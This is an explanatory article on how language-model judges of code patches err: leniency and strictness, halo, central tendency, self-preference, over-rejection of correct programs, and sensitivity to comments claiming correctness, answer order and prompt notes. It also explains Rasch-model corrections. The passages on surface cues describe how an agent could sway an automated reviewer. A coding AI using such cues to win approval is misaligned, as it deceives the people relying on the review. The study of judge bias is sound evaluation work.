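# Modeling rater bias when language models grade code written by other models

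## Models as graders of code, and the rating errors to look for

A coding agent is a language model, together with its tools and surrounding software, that writes or changes code over many steps. It usually produces a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code submitted as one solution to a task. Tests and human reviewers used to decide whether a patch was good enough, but now a second language model often does. A model that scores, ranks or accepts another model's output is called a judge.

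Some of the mistakes judges make follow a pattern. One judge may score everything too low, another may let its score for one quality influence its scores for all the others, and a third may rarely give scores outside the middle of the scale. Examination boards have long seen the same patterns in human markers, and researchers in educational measurement, the field that studies tests and grades, have built statistical models of them. How much each pattern matters for code depends on what people use the judge for.

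### What judges decide

An agent that runs twice on the same task will often produce two different patches, so a simple way to get better results is to run it many times and have a judge model pick the best patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues where a task counts as solved if the project's hidden tests pass, and drew 16 patches per task from a small open model. Random picks solved 39.6% of the tasks, the judge's picks solved 54.2%, and perfect picks would have solved 65.6%. The gain can be much smaller when the candidates are few and strong. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the judge chose among three patches, each from a different model, and its picks solved 78.2% of the tasks. The best of the three models solved 76.8% on its own, so the judge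 added 1.4 percentage points.

Language-model judges also approve changes to working software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that passes each change through eligibility rules, a risk model and, for most kinds of change, a language-model judge. The judge can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, but this is weak evidence about the judge because RADAR takes in only changes that already looked fairly safe.

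Other companies have moved the same way. Since September 2026 administrators can let an approval by GitHub's assistant Copilot count toward the approvals a change needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the setting is off by default. At Anthropic, models do most of the reading of changes to the coding tool Claude Code, and a classifier sets whether no person, one person or two must approve, as Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (The sponsor sells AI code review.)

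A third use is comparing agents. A team runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same tasks, has a judge score both, and ships the new version if it scores higher.

The fourth is training. In reinforcement learning, an agent produces patches, each patch earns a reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The reward normally comes from running tests, but *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's score instead. During reinforcement learning, its agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% to 62.0%, compared with a final score of 62.4% for the same agent trained on real test runs.

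### Where tests fall short

Model graders are needed mostly because code often has no tests, or has tests that nobody can run. Zeng and colleagues point out that many private, corporate and old codebases have no usable test suite, or no environment that anyone can rebuild. Even where a test suite exists, somebody has to pin the dependencies, find the relevant tests and write scripts to run them for each project.

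Tests that do run can be incomplete. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.78%) failed them. In one task, the original test tried only a text password, and 25 patches that passed it fail the stronger test, which also tries other kinds of value. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts an audit in which a lower share, 68 of 877 patches, failed when run against all the tests that the projects' developers had already written. Newly generated tests in the same audit flagged 260 of the 877 for behaving differently from the reference fix, though such a difference does not prove a patch wrong. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a project's history can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change.

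According to *Decided or Open?* (2026), a failed test shows that a patch is wrong, but a pass shows little. Even a failure can come from a broken build. A test run is therefore best treated as a reference outcome, a result to check a judge's verdict against, rather than as the truth.

### Four forms of verdict

The simplest verdict is pass or fail. Zeng and colleagues' judge outputs a 1 or a 0, and the probability it assigns to the 1 serves as a finer score. A judge can also rate code on a scale, as with RADAR's ten-point confidence score.

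Raghavendra and colleagues split the verdict into a checklist. An agent first explores the codebase and writes a list of criteria for the task, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria cover the extent of the edits, agreement with the issue, the absence of cheating and the behaviour when the code runs. The judge answers yes or no to each, and the patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

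In the last form, the grader chooses between two candidates. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) studies this choice for generated code, repairs and unit tests.

Which rating errors can do harm depends on the form of the verdict and how people use it. A judge that scores every patch one point too low still picks the better of two patches and the best of 16. Its scores also work as rewards in the training method that Zeng and colleagues used, because that method subtracts the average reward for the same task from each reward, which cancels the error. But if a patch needs at least 8 out of 10 to be accepted, the same judge rejects every patch that deserves exactly 8.

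### Severity, halo and central tendency

A rater effect is a systematic difference in scores that comes from the rater and not from the work rated. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, an editorial on the measurement of human ratings, lists the well-documented ones. Three of them matter most here:

- Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters, or than a reference, on the same work. Its opposite is leniency.
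- Halo is the spill of one impression into scores on criteria that the rater should judge separately.
- Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the rating scale.

Suppose three judges score four patches from 1 to 5 on correctness, scope (whether the patch changes only what it must) and readability, in that order. The numbers below are invented. The reference column holds an expert's scores, and the brackets give the total for each patch.

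| Patch | Reference | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 2, 4 (11) | 4, 1, 3 (8) | 5, 4, 5 (14) | 4, 3, 3 (10) |
| 2 | 3, 5, 2 (10) | 2, 4, 1 (7) | 3, 3, 3 (9) | 3, 4, 3 (10) |
| 3 | 2, 3, 2 (7) | 1, 2, 1 (4) | 2, 2, 2 (6) | 2, 3, 2 (7) |
| 4 | 2, 2, 4 (8) | 1, 1, 3 (5) | 2, 2, 3 (7) | 3, 3, 3 (9) |
| Mean score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Judge A is severe. Every one of its scores is a point below the reference, and nothing else is wrong with it.

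Judge B shows halo. Its average and all its correctness scores match the expert's, but its scores on the other two criteria track correctness too closely. Patch 1 works but sprawls across the codebase, and B gives it a 4 for scope where the expert gave a 2. Some similarity between criteria is real, since a careful patch tends to be good in several ways at once, so halo refers only to the similarity beyond that.

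Judge C shows central tendency. Eight of its twelve scores are 3s, compared with two in the reference, and it never uses a 1 or a 5. Like judge B's, its average matches the reference, so a check for severity alone would flag neither judge.

A rater's severity can be measured against the other raters or against an outside reference, and the two measures can disagree. Wu (2017), in *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects*, uses only the other raters, and warns that a rater who is harsh in this sense has not necessarily made any errors. The rater who differs from the rest may be the best of the group. Without the reference column, the table would still show judge A as a point harsher than B and C, but not whether A is too harsh or the other two are too lenient.

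Eckes also lists an effect in which a rater is harsh or lenient depending on a feature of the case, such as the examinee's group. For code, an obvious feature is which model wrote the patch.

### Systematic error, random error and what correlation misses

In the simplest model that Wu describes, a score is a sum. With the sign chosen so that a harsher rater has a higher severity, it reads:

score = quality of the work − severity of the rater + random error

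Random error has no fixed direction, so averaging shrinks it. The average of four independent gradings has half the random spread of a single grading. Severity is the same in all four, so averaging does not change it. Zeng and colleagues can therefore reduce the noise in their rewards by grading each patch several times, but doing so would not correct a judge that is too lenient.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured the random part of rating error directly. They had a judge grade the same checklist items five times and counted an item as flaky if any of the five answers differed. With checklists from a strong model, 2% of the items were flaky, compared with 9% for those from a weaker model. These figures are low, but they leave out errors that the judge repeats all five times. Zhao and colleagues therefore test separately whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical case and whether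 irrelevant cues in the prompt push the verdict in a particular direction. Some errors fall between random noise and directional bias. A judge can misread a particular patch the same way every time, so grading that patch again does not help, but such misreadings may cancel out over many patches.

The usual check on a judge is to correlate its scores with a reference, but this does not detect severity. The expert's totals for the four patches are 11, 10, 7 and 8, with a mean of 9. Judge A's are 8, 7, 4 and 5, with a mean of 6. Both sets lie +2, +1, −2 and −1 from their means. Correlation depends only on these distances, so it is exactly 1 here and would still be 1 if A were ten points too harsh. Judge B's totals correlate with the expert's at 0.92 and judge C's at 0.90, so A is the best of the three on this measure.

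If a patch needs a total of at least 9 to pass, patches 1 and 2 pass on the expert's scores. Judge B passes the same two, judge C passes those and patch 4, and judge A passes none. Judge A has the perfect correlation but gets half of the decisions wrong, more than any other judge.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found a related problem in real comparisons of agents. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of agent versions. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts alone pointed to an upgrade that the test runs could not establish, despite rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. Constant severity is an unlikely cause, since it would lower both versions alike. The correlations did not reveal the problem either, and they do not measure agreement in level, meaning whether a 9 from the judge stands for the same quality as a 9 from the reference.

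When a judge accepts or rejects code, counting its two kinds of mistake separately is more useful. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad code that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good code that it rejects. In the example, judge C accepts one of the two bad patches, a false acceptance rate of 50%, and rejects no good ones. Judge A accepts no bad patches but rejects all the good ones. The two mistakes also have different consequences. In RADAR, a change that the judge rejects goes to a human reviewer, who has to spend time on it, whereas a bad change that the judge accepts can end up in the product.

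Judge A's mistakes are easy to correct once its severity is known. Lowering its passing score from 9 to 6 makes it pass exactly the right two patches. Judge B's are harder to correct because its scope scores have zero correlation with the expert's, and changing the passing score can't add the missing information. Judge C gives patches 1 and 2 the same total, so no passing score can separate them either.

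For each of these errors, we need to ask whether a statistical model can find it and whether the model can then remove it. The main candidate is the many-facet Rasch model (the facet model), which explains each rating by the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. It starts from the differences between raters, without using the table's reference column, and an error that all the judges share produces no such difference.

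## Leniency, strictness and surface cues in code judging

In its basic form, a facet model gives each judge a single number for severity. That suits judge A in the invented table, whose scores were all one point too low. Real judges are less tidy, and experiments on code have found errors of three shapes:

- A constant shift makes a judge stricter or more lenient by roughly the same amount on everything it grades.
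- A shift on some kinds of code appears only when the code has a certain feature, such as a comment that vouches for it.
- A shift caused by the prompt appears when the instructions or the presentation change and the code does not.

Most of these experiments asked judges for a pass or a fail, so severity shows up in two rates. A judge that becomes stricter accepts less of the good code and also less of the bad code. How well it tells the two apart is a separate matter, which the Youden index measures. The index is the share of good code that a judge passes minus the share of bad code that it passes. A perfect judge has an index of 1, and a judge that ignores the code has an index of 0. (An extremely strict or lenient judge also ends up near 0, because it gives almost everything the same verdict.)

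### Judges that are stricter across the board

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. People wrote all 2,000 programs, and the researchers removed the comments. Six judges then read each problem and program and decided, without tests or a model answer, whether the program was correct. The judges are old now and their error rates are out of date, but the results on the unaltered programs are still a clear example of severity.

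On C++, GPT-4o accepted 89.5% of the correct programs and 41.6% of the incorrect ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 65.2% and 20.7%. The two were about equally accurate overall, at 74% and 72%, with Youden indices of 0.48 and 0.45, but GPT-4o was more lenient. The same was true in Python, Java and JavaScript, as expected from a constant shift in leniency.

Which of these judges is more accurate depends on how many of the programs are correct. If 90 out of 100 C++ programs are correct, GPT-4o's error rates imply about 14 wrong verdicts and Claude's about 33. If only 10 are correct, GPT-4o's rates imply about 38 and Claude's about 22.

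Judges from 2026 differ in severity too. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models accept or reject short Python and Java programs. Together they accepted about 1% of the buggy programs, but the share of correct programs they rejected ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also cites an experiment on the hardware language Verilog, where twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, so the stricter judges could catch few additional bugs.

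Real agent work is much harder to judge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to judge changes that coding agents had submitted as finished. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request. The judges could run the code and write their own tests.

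Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations and rejected only 7.8% of the correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% and rejected 58.4%. The other judges split the same way, with all the Claude, GLM and Kimi models lenient and all three GPT models strict. The GPT models were much less strict with their own code, a pattern that belongs with self-preference. In Moon and colleagues' older experiment, GPT-4o was the lenient judge and Claude the strict one, so severity seems to depend on the particular model and setting, not on the company that made the model.

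The judges' poor ability to tell working implementations from wrong ones was a bigger problem here than their severity. No judge had a Youden index above 0.15, and Astra's was at most 0.01. Making Astra more lenient would bring its acceptance rate closer to that of Opus, but its verdicts would still carry almost no information about which implementations work. This is partly because the cases were hard. An agent had already worked on each wrong implementation until it seemed finished, which removes the obvious failures. The judges' own tests did not solve the problem either. Those tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and leaving out the other reviews changed no rate by more than two points.

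Claude judges were lenient with single patches as well. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) selected 90 patches to the web framework Django that had all passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. After a check of the labels, 55 counted as wrong, nearly all because they failed the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each judged every patch at three effort levels. Overall, they accepted the wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected the correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%).

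### Features of the code that move the verdict

After measuring the baseline, Moon and colleagues changed the programs in six ways that did not affect their behaviour. Four were comments: a claim that the code is correct, a hint that an expert wrote it, a hint that a beginner wrote it, and a false description of what the code does. The other two were new variable names and an unused function.

The claim of correctness and the false description had the largest effects. The rates below are for C++, and the Youden index is calculated from them.

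| Judge | Comments added | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Youden index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | None | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | Claim of correctness | 94.8% | 51.0% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | False description | 67.1% | 25.5% | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 65.2% | 20.7% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claim of correctness | 81.8% | 36.5% | 0.45 |
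| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | False description | 50.7% | 13.7% | 0.37 |

When the code included a comment that it was correct, Claude accepted about 16 percentage points more of both the good and the bad programs. Its ability to tell them apart did not change, so the comment had the same effect as a lower passing score. False descriptions made GPT-4o stricter, reducing its acceptance rate from 89.5% to 67.1% for good programs and from 41.6% to 25.5% for bad ones. These rates are close to Claude's on unaltered code, so a few lines of comment shifted GPT-4o by nearly the whole difference in severity between the two judges.

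The judges only had to decide whether the program worked, and the comments didn't affect that. A human reviewer might still fairly object to a comment that misdescribes the code.

The other alterations had smaller effects. Averaged over judges and languages, the hint about a beginner changed accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 15.3 for the false descriptions. New variable names changed it by 4.3 points, mostly by making judges more likely to accept programs. One unused function changed it by 3.1 points, in no consistent direction. But when Moon and colleagues added much more unused code to the Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect ones. Its acceptance rate for incorrect programs rose from 36.5% to 53.4%.

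Moon and colleagues tested whether instructing Gemini to reason about test cases before judging Python code would reduce these biases. The false descriptions lost most of their effect, lowering acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The claim of correctness kept nearly all of its effect on those programs (8.1 points, down from 8.4). The new instructions also made Gemini stricter on unaltered code, where it accepted 63.8% of the correct programs, down from 79.7%.

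It is unclear how far all this applies to current judges. Added comments barely changed scores in a style audit described in the section on judge error and coding agents.

A judge can also give the wrong weight to real qualities of the code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 judges with developers' choices between two candidates, using about 500 examples each from code completion, requested edits and programming chats. The best judges beat random guessing by only 6 to 18 points, even after the researchers excluded cases where a judge changed its choice when the two candidates swapped places.

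To find out what the judges wanted, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of criteria for each setting, such as clarity or robustness. A language model marked which candidate did better on each criterion: −1 for the first candidate, 1 for the second and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's choices. In simplified form:

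log-odds of choosing the second candidate = constant + sum of (weight of criterion × mark on criterion)

A judge overweights a criterion when it gives that criterion more weight than developers do. Across the judges, weights differed significantly from the developers' on eight criteria. In code completion, judges overweighted whether the logic fitted the task. They underweighted clarity in both completion and edits. In chats, they favored explanation, including longer explanations, while developers preferred answers with detail specific to their problem.

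These errors depend on the code. Severity in the usual sense doesn't contribute to them, because it cancels out when a judge compares two candidates. The errors are judged against the original developer's taste rather than correctness, and people disagree about taste too. On 30 examples from each setting, the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original developer 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chats.

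### Cues and instructions in the prompt

The order in which two candidates appear in the prompt matters a good deal. In Mittal and colleagues' completion data, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68.1% of the cases where its choice stayed the same when the candidates swapped places, but on only 55.6% of all cases. The gap between the two rates was 8 to 24 percentage points for general-purpose models and as much as 45 points for models trained as judges.

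Zhao and colleagues tested order together with eleven other cues. They used 5,352 pairs of one good and one bad answer, covering generated code, repairs and unit tests. In each run they added a short note to the prompt, such as a remark on the answers' tone or origin, and left the answers unchanged. The note always described the first answer, and they put the good answer first in some runs and second in others. Varying the order makes it possible to distinguish a judge that has become more accurate from one that has only started to prefer the first answer.

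When judging generated code without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, picked the good answer 61.0% of the time when that answer came first and 44.3% of the time when it came second. With a note that described the first answer as confident in tone, the figures were 92.6% and 8.4%. The model now chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, so a test that always put the good answer first would have made the model look much more accurate.

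The larger Qwen3-4B was less affected. A note that called the first answer a refined version raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when that answer was right, and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when it was wrong. The average over the two orders hardly changed (71.5% without the note and 71.1% with it), so the note shifted the judge's preference toward the first answer without changing how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones. But Zhao and colleagues report that the general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, so its figures describe a selected set of cases.

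The most striking result for a stronger judge, a GPT model, is that its accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when a note attributed the correct answer to a well-known model and the wrong one to an anonymous system. (The paper's introduction attributes the fall to a distracting remark, but the detailed results list 60.96% for that cue.) It would be strange for a flattering note to make the judge choose the right answer less often. The GPT results cover only one order, so they can't show whether the judge distrusted the note or got worse at judging.

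The GPT results have a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues report 36 overall scores for that judge, and every one equals the corresponding Qwen3-4B score plus a constant, which is 12.48 points for generated code, 8.50 for repairs and 19.03 for unit tests. The fall of 14.95 points is therefore exactly Qwen3-4B's fall. Two different models would not match to the second decimal in 36 measurements, so the GPT figures should not count as independent evidence unless Zhao and colleagues can explain the match. The remaining results are good evidence that notes in the prompt can sway small judges.

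A prompt can also shift verdicts when nobody is trying to make an answer look better. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five judges more than 700 pairs of short Python programs, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The judges decided whether each program met a written requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or a no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

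On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose only from 25.6% to 34.1%, so the effect depended heavily on the judge. Farrag calculates that the average false rejection rate across all five judges and three sets of problems rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The Youden index computed from those averages fell from 0.47 to 0.31, which means that the longer prompt made the judges stricter but, on average, worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

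Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that judges gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half (48.2%) were alleged logic errors, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14.1% were failures to meet requirements that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected a program and then argued that the program was fine.

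To correct false rejections, they ran both the judge's proposed fix and the original program on the tests. They overturned the rejection if the two behaved alike or if the fix failed where the original passed. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but usually raised the false acceptance rate slightly.

Farrag repeated the experiment with the six current judges and found a much smaller effect. On programs whose labels had passed an audit, the false rejection rate rose from 10.6% under the shortest prompt to 16.0% under the longest. Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance under the shortest prompt to rejection under the longest and only 22 changed the other way, so the rise is more than random error. It ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Teams may still want the longest prompt,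 because when a judge rightly rejected a buggy program, the judge's fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

Effort settings also change verdicts. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, moving from low to high effort cut Opus's false acceptance rate from 67% to 45% and Haiku's from 78% to 51%. Sonnet's fell from 65% to 49%, but that drop could have been due to chance. When judges rejected more code at high effort, they often named the defect that the stronger tests check, which suggests that they found more bugs rather than just rejecting more often.

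### Strict judges or wrong labels?

All these error rates depend on labels, and some of the labels were wrong. Farrag found that the released tests for MBPP, the largest of Jin and Chen's three sets, defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. The set's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so a single bad label could count against a judge about six times.

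Many supposedly correct programs had defects that even an audit with stronger tests had missed. Farrag examined 135 that at least one judge had rejected under the longest prompt. Seventy-seven were defective, only 23 showed no defect, and most of the rest were ambiguous. Many of the defects were obscure, such as a wrong answer for extremely large numbers, but the judges had often described them correctly. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for the shortest prompt and 5.9% for the longest. Much of the judges' apparent strictness on these programs therefore came from correctly rejecting defective code.

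The corrected figures may make the judges look slightly better than they are. Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, which can turn a judge's mistake into a success but seldom the reverse. Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking all 90 of their labels. Eight patches changed from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. They also found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32, the data no longer support the claim that high effort beats low effort for any of the three models.

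Comparisons between judges are less affected by bad labels, since every judge is measured against the same ones. But a judge that finds more of the defects the labels miss will still look harsher than the others, which could explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash.

### Sorting the errors by shape

The shape of an error determines what can remove it.

| Error | Shape | What could remove it |
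| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o accepts more C++ programs of both kinds than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Moon and colleagues) | Constant shift | One correction for each judge |
| Comments raise or lower acceptance (Moon and colleagues) | Shift on some kinds of code | Removing comments before judging, or a separate correction for code that has them |
| Judges overvalue explanation in chats (Mittal and colleagues) | Shift on some kinds of code | New weights for the criteria |
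| The order of answers, or a note about them, changes the choice (Zhao and colleagues) | Shift caused by the prompt | Judging both orders and leaving out the notes |
| Asking for a fix raises false rejection (Jin and Chen; Farrag) | Shift caused by the prompt | One fixed prompt, or a check that runs the fix |

The near-random verdicts in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment do not fit in the table. A correction for severity could even out those judges' approval rates, but it cannot show which implementations work.

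Whether an error affects all patches equally or favours some of them can depend on the comparison. If the judge receives the same request for a fix with every patch, the extra strictness applies to all of them and becomes part of the judge's severity. This is only approximately true, since in Farrag's data the request added 3.3 points to false rejection on HumanEval and 6.9 points on Java versions of the same problems. But if one coding agent habitually writes comments that vouch for its own code and a rival agent does not, a judge that trusts such surface cues will favour the first agent. Raising or lowering all of the judge's scores by the same amount does not remove that advantage.

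## How a facet model separates a judge's severity from the quality of the code

Average scores are a poor guide to which of two judges is stricter, because the judges may have graded different code. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes describes 18 human raters who scored essays from an exam in German as a foreign language, using three criteria and a scale from 2 to 5. Rater 10 gave a slightly lower average than Rater 15 (3.48 against 3.58) but had received weaker essays. On essays of average quality, Rater 10 would have given about 3.94 points and Rater 15 only 3.32, so Rater 15 was the stricter of the two.

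These corrected figures come from the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989.

### From two terms to four

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960. It has two terms, a person's ability and a test item's difficulty, as Linacre explains in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. For a judge that decides whether a patch meets a criterion, the quality of the patch takes the place of ability:

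log(P / (1 − P)) = quality − criterion difficulty

P is the probability that the patch passes, and P / (1 − P) is the odds of passing. The natural logarithm of the odds is measured in logits. If quality equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the patch passes half the time. Each extra logit of quality multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so a patch passes 73% of the time when its quality is one logit above the criterion's difficulty and 88% of the time when it is two logits above.

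The facet model adds two things. Rating scales have more than two scores, so the model compares each score with the one just below it and gives each of these steps a threshold. It also includes the rater's severity:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the judge gives the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that it gives the next lower score. All the terms on the right are in logits:

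- Quality belongs to the patch. It is the only term that raises the score.
- Criterion difficulty is high when patches seldom score well on a criterion. Judges might, for example, give fewer high marks for scope than for readability.
- Severity belongs to the judge, and it lowers the log-odds of every step by the same amount.
- Threshold_k belongs to the step from k−1 to k. The two scores are equally likely when quality minus difficulty minus severity equals the threshold.

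In this basic version, all judges share the same thresholds. The discussion of central tendency covers thresholds that differ between judges. Pass-or-fail verdicts have only one step, so its threshold can be set to 0, and the formula becomes Rasch's original with the judge's severity subtracted.

The model also assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality. That is a strong assumption for code, because a patch can work perfectly and still change far more files than it should.

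### One patch, two judges

Suppose two judges score the same patch from 0 to 3. The patch has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. The lenient judge has a severity of 0, and the strict judge has a severity of 1.

For the lenient judge, the log-odds of the three steps are:

- from 0 to 1: 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1) = 2
- from 1 to 2: 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1
- from 2 to 3: 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

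The strict judge's severity takes one more logit from each step, which leaves 1, 0 and −1.

These log-odds can be turned into probabilities by first giving each score a weight. A score of 0 has a weight of 1, and each higher score has the weight of the score below it multiplied by e (about 2.72) to the power of the step's log-odds. For the lenient judge, a score of 1 has a weight of e² = 7.39, a 2 has 7.39 × 2.72 = 20.09, and a 3 has 20.09 × 1 = 20.09. The probability of each score is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

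| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge: weight | 1 | 7.39 | 20.09 | 20.09 | 48.56 |
| Lenient judge: probability | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 100% |
| Strict judge: weight | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1 | 7.44 |
| Strict judge: probability | 13.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 100% |

The average score is the sum of each score times its probability. This is 0.152 + 2 × 0.414 + 3 × 0.414 = 2.22 for the lenient judge and 0.366 + 2 × 0.366 + 3 × 0.134 = 1.50 for the strict judge.

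One logit of severity lowers this patch's average score by 0.72 points. An excellent patch with a quality of 4 would lose much less, averaging 2.95 from the lenient judge and 2.87 from the strict one, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ. The same severity in logits therefore takes more points off some patches than others, unlike in the simple sum that Wu uses, where severity takes the same number of points off every patch.

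### Getting the severity back from the scores

Now suppose we have only the scores. If both judges grade many patches like this one, the lenient judge gives as many 3s as 2s, so its log-odds for the step from 2 to 3 are 0. The strict judge gives about 13.4 3s for every 36.6 2s, and the logarithm of 13.4/36.6 is −1. The difference is one logit, which is the difference in severity. The step from 1 to 2 also gives a difference of one logit, with log-odds of 1 for the lenient judge and 0 for the strict one. The quality of the patches, the criterion's difficulty and the threshold cancel because they are the same for both judges.

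The average scores work too, if we know the thresholds. Each value of quality minus difficulty minus severity predicts one average score:

| Quality − difficulty − severity | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 2.87 | 2.95 |

An average of 2.22 corresponds to 1 logit and an average of 1.50 to 0 logits, so the judges again differ by one logit.

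In real data, patches vary in quality and the thresholds are unknown, so a program has to estimate everything at once. It starts with rough guesses and uses the formula to predict the total points each judge gives and each patch and criterion receives. If a judge gave fewer points than predicted, the program raises its severity. If a patch received more than predicted, the program raises its quality. It also adjusts the thresholds until the predicted numbers of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s match the actual numbers. Each change affects the other predictions, so the program repeats the process until all the predicted totals match the real ones. Winsteps explains that the resulting estimates are the maximum-likelihood solution, meaning they make the observed scores most probable. The method works even when some scores are missing, because the program makes predictions only for scores that exist.

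When all judges score the same patches on the same criteria, the model's estimate of a judge's severity depends only on the judge's total score. In the invented table of judges A, B and C, judge A gave a total of 24 points and judges B and C gave 36 each. The model would estimate A to be the strictest and B and C to be equally severe, even though B's scores show halo and C's show central tendency.

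A patch with the highest or lowest possible total has no finite quality estimate. For example, if every judge gives a patch a 3 on every criterion, the predicted score gets closer to 3 as quality rises but never reaches it. In the German exam, 18 examinees had all-top or all-bottom scores from their two raters. On easy coding tasks, many patches could get the highest total.

Each severity estimate has a standard error, which shrinks as the rater grades more work. Two of the exam's raters had severities of 1.83 and 1.21 logits, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.22. The difference of 0.62 is a little over twice its own standard error, so the two raters probably differ in severity.

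Finally, the program can use the estimates to compute a corrected score called a fair average, which is the score the model predicts a piece of work would get from a rater of average severity. One examinee happened to be graded by the two strictest of the 18 raters and averaged 4.33 points, which rounds to level 4. The examinee's fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. A check of agreement would not have revealed the problem, since those two raters agreed exactly on 12 of the 20 essays they shared, largely because both were harsh. Across the exam, the correction changed the level of 53 examinees (17.3%), although fair and observed averages had a correlation of 0.96.

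### Where to put zero

The scores determine differences between judges, but not where zero lies on the scale. If we add one logit to the quality of every patch and one logit to the severity of every judge, the additions cancel and every prediction stays the same. The analyst therefore has to set the zero point by convention. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes sets the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to 0, makes the thresholds add up to 0, and leaves the quality of the essays unconstrained.

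With this convention, a severity of 0 means that a judge is as severe as the panel's average, not that its grades are correct. All the Claude judges in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were lenient, but a panel of only those judges would have an average severity of 0, and the least lenient of them would appear severe.

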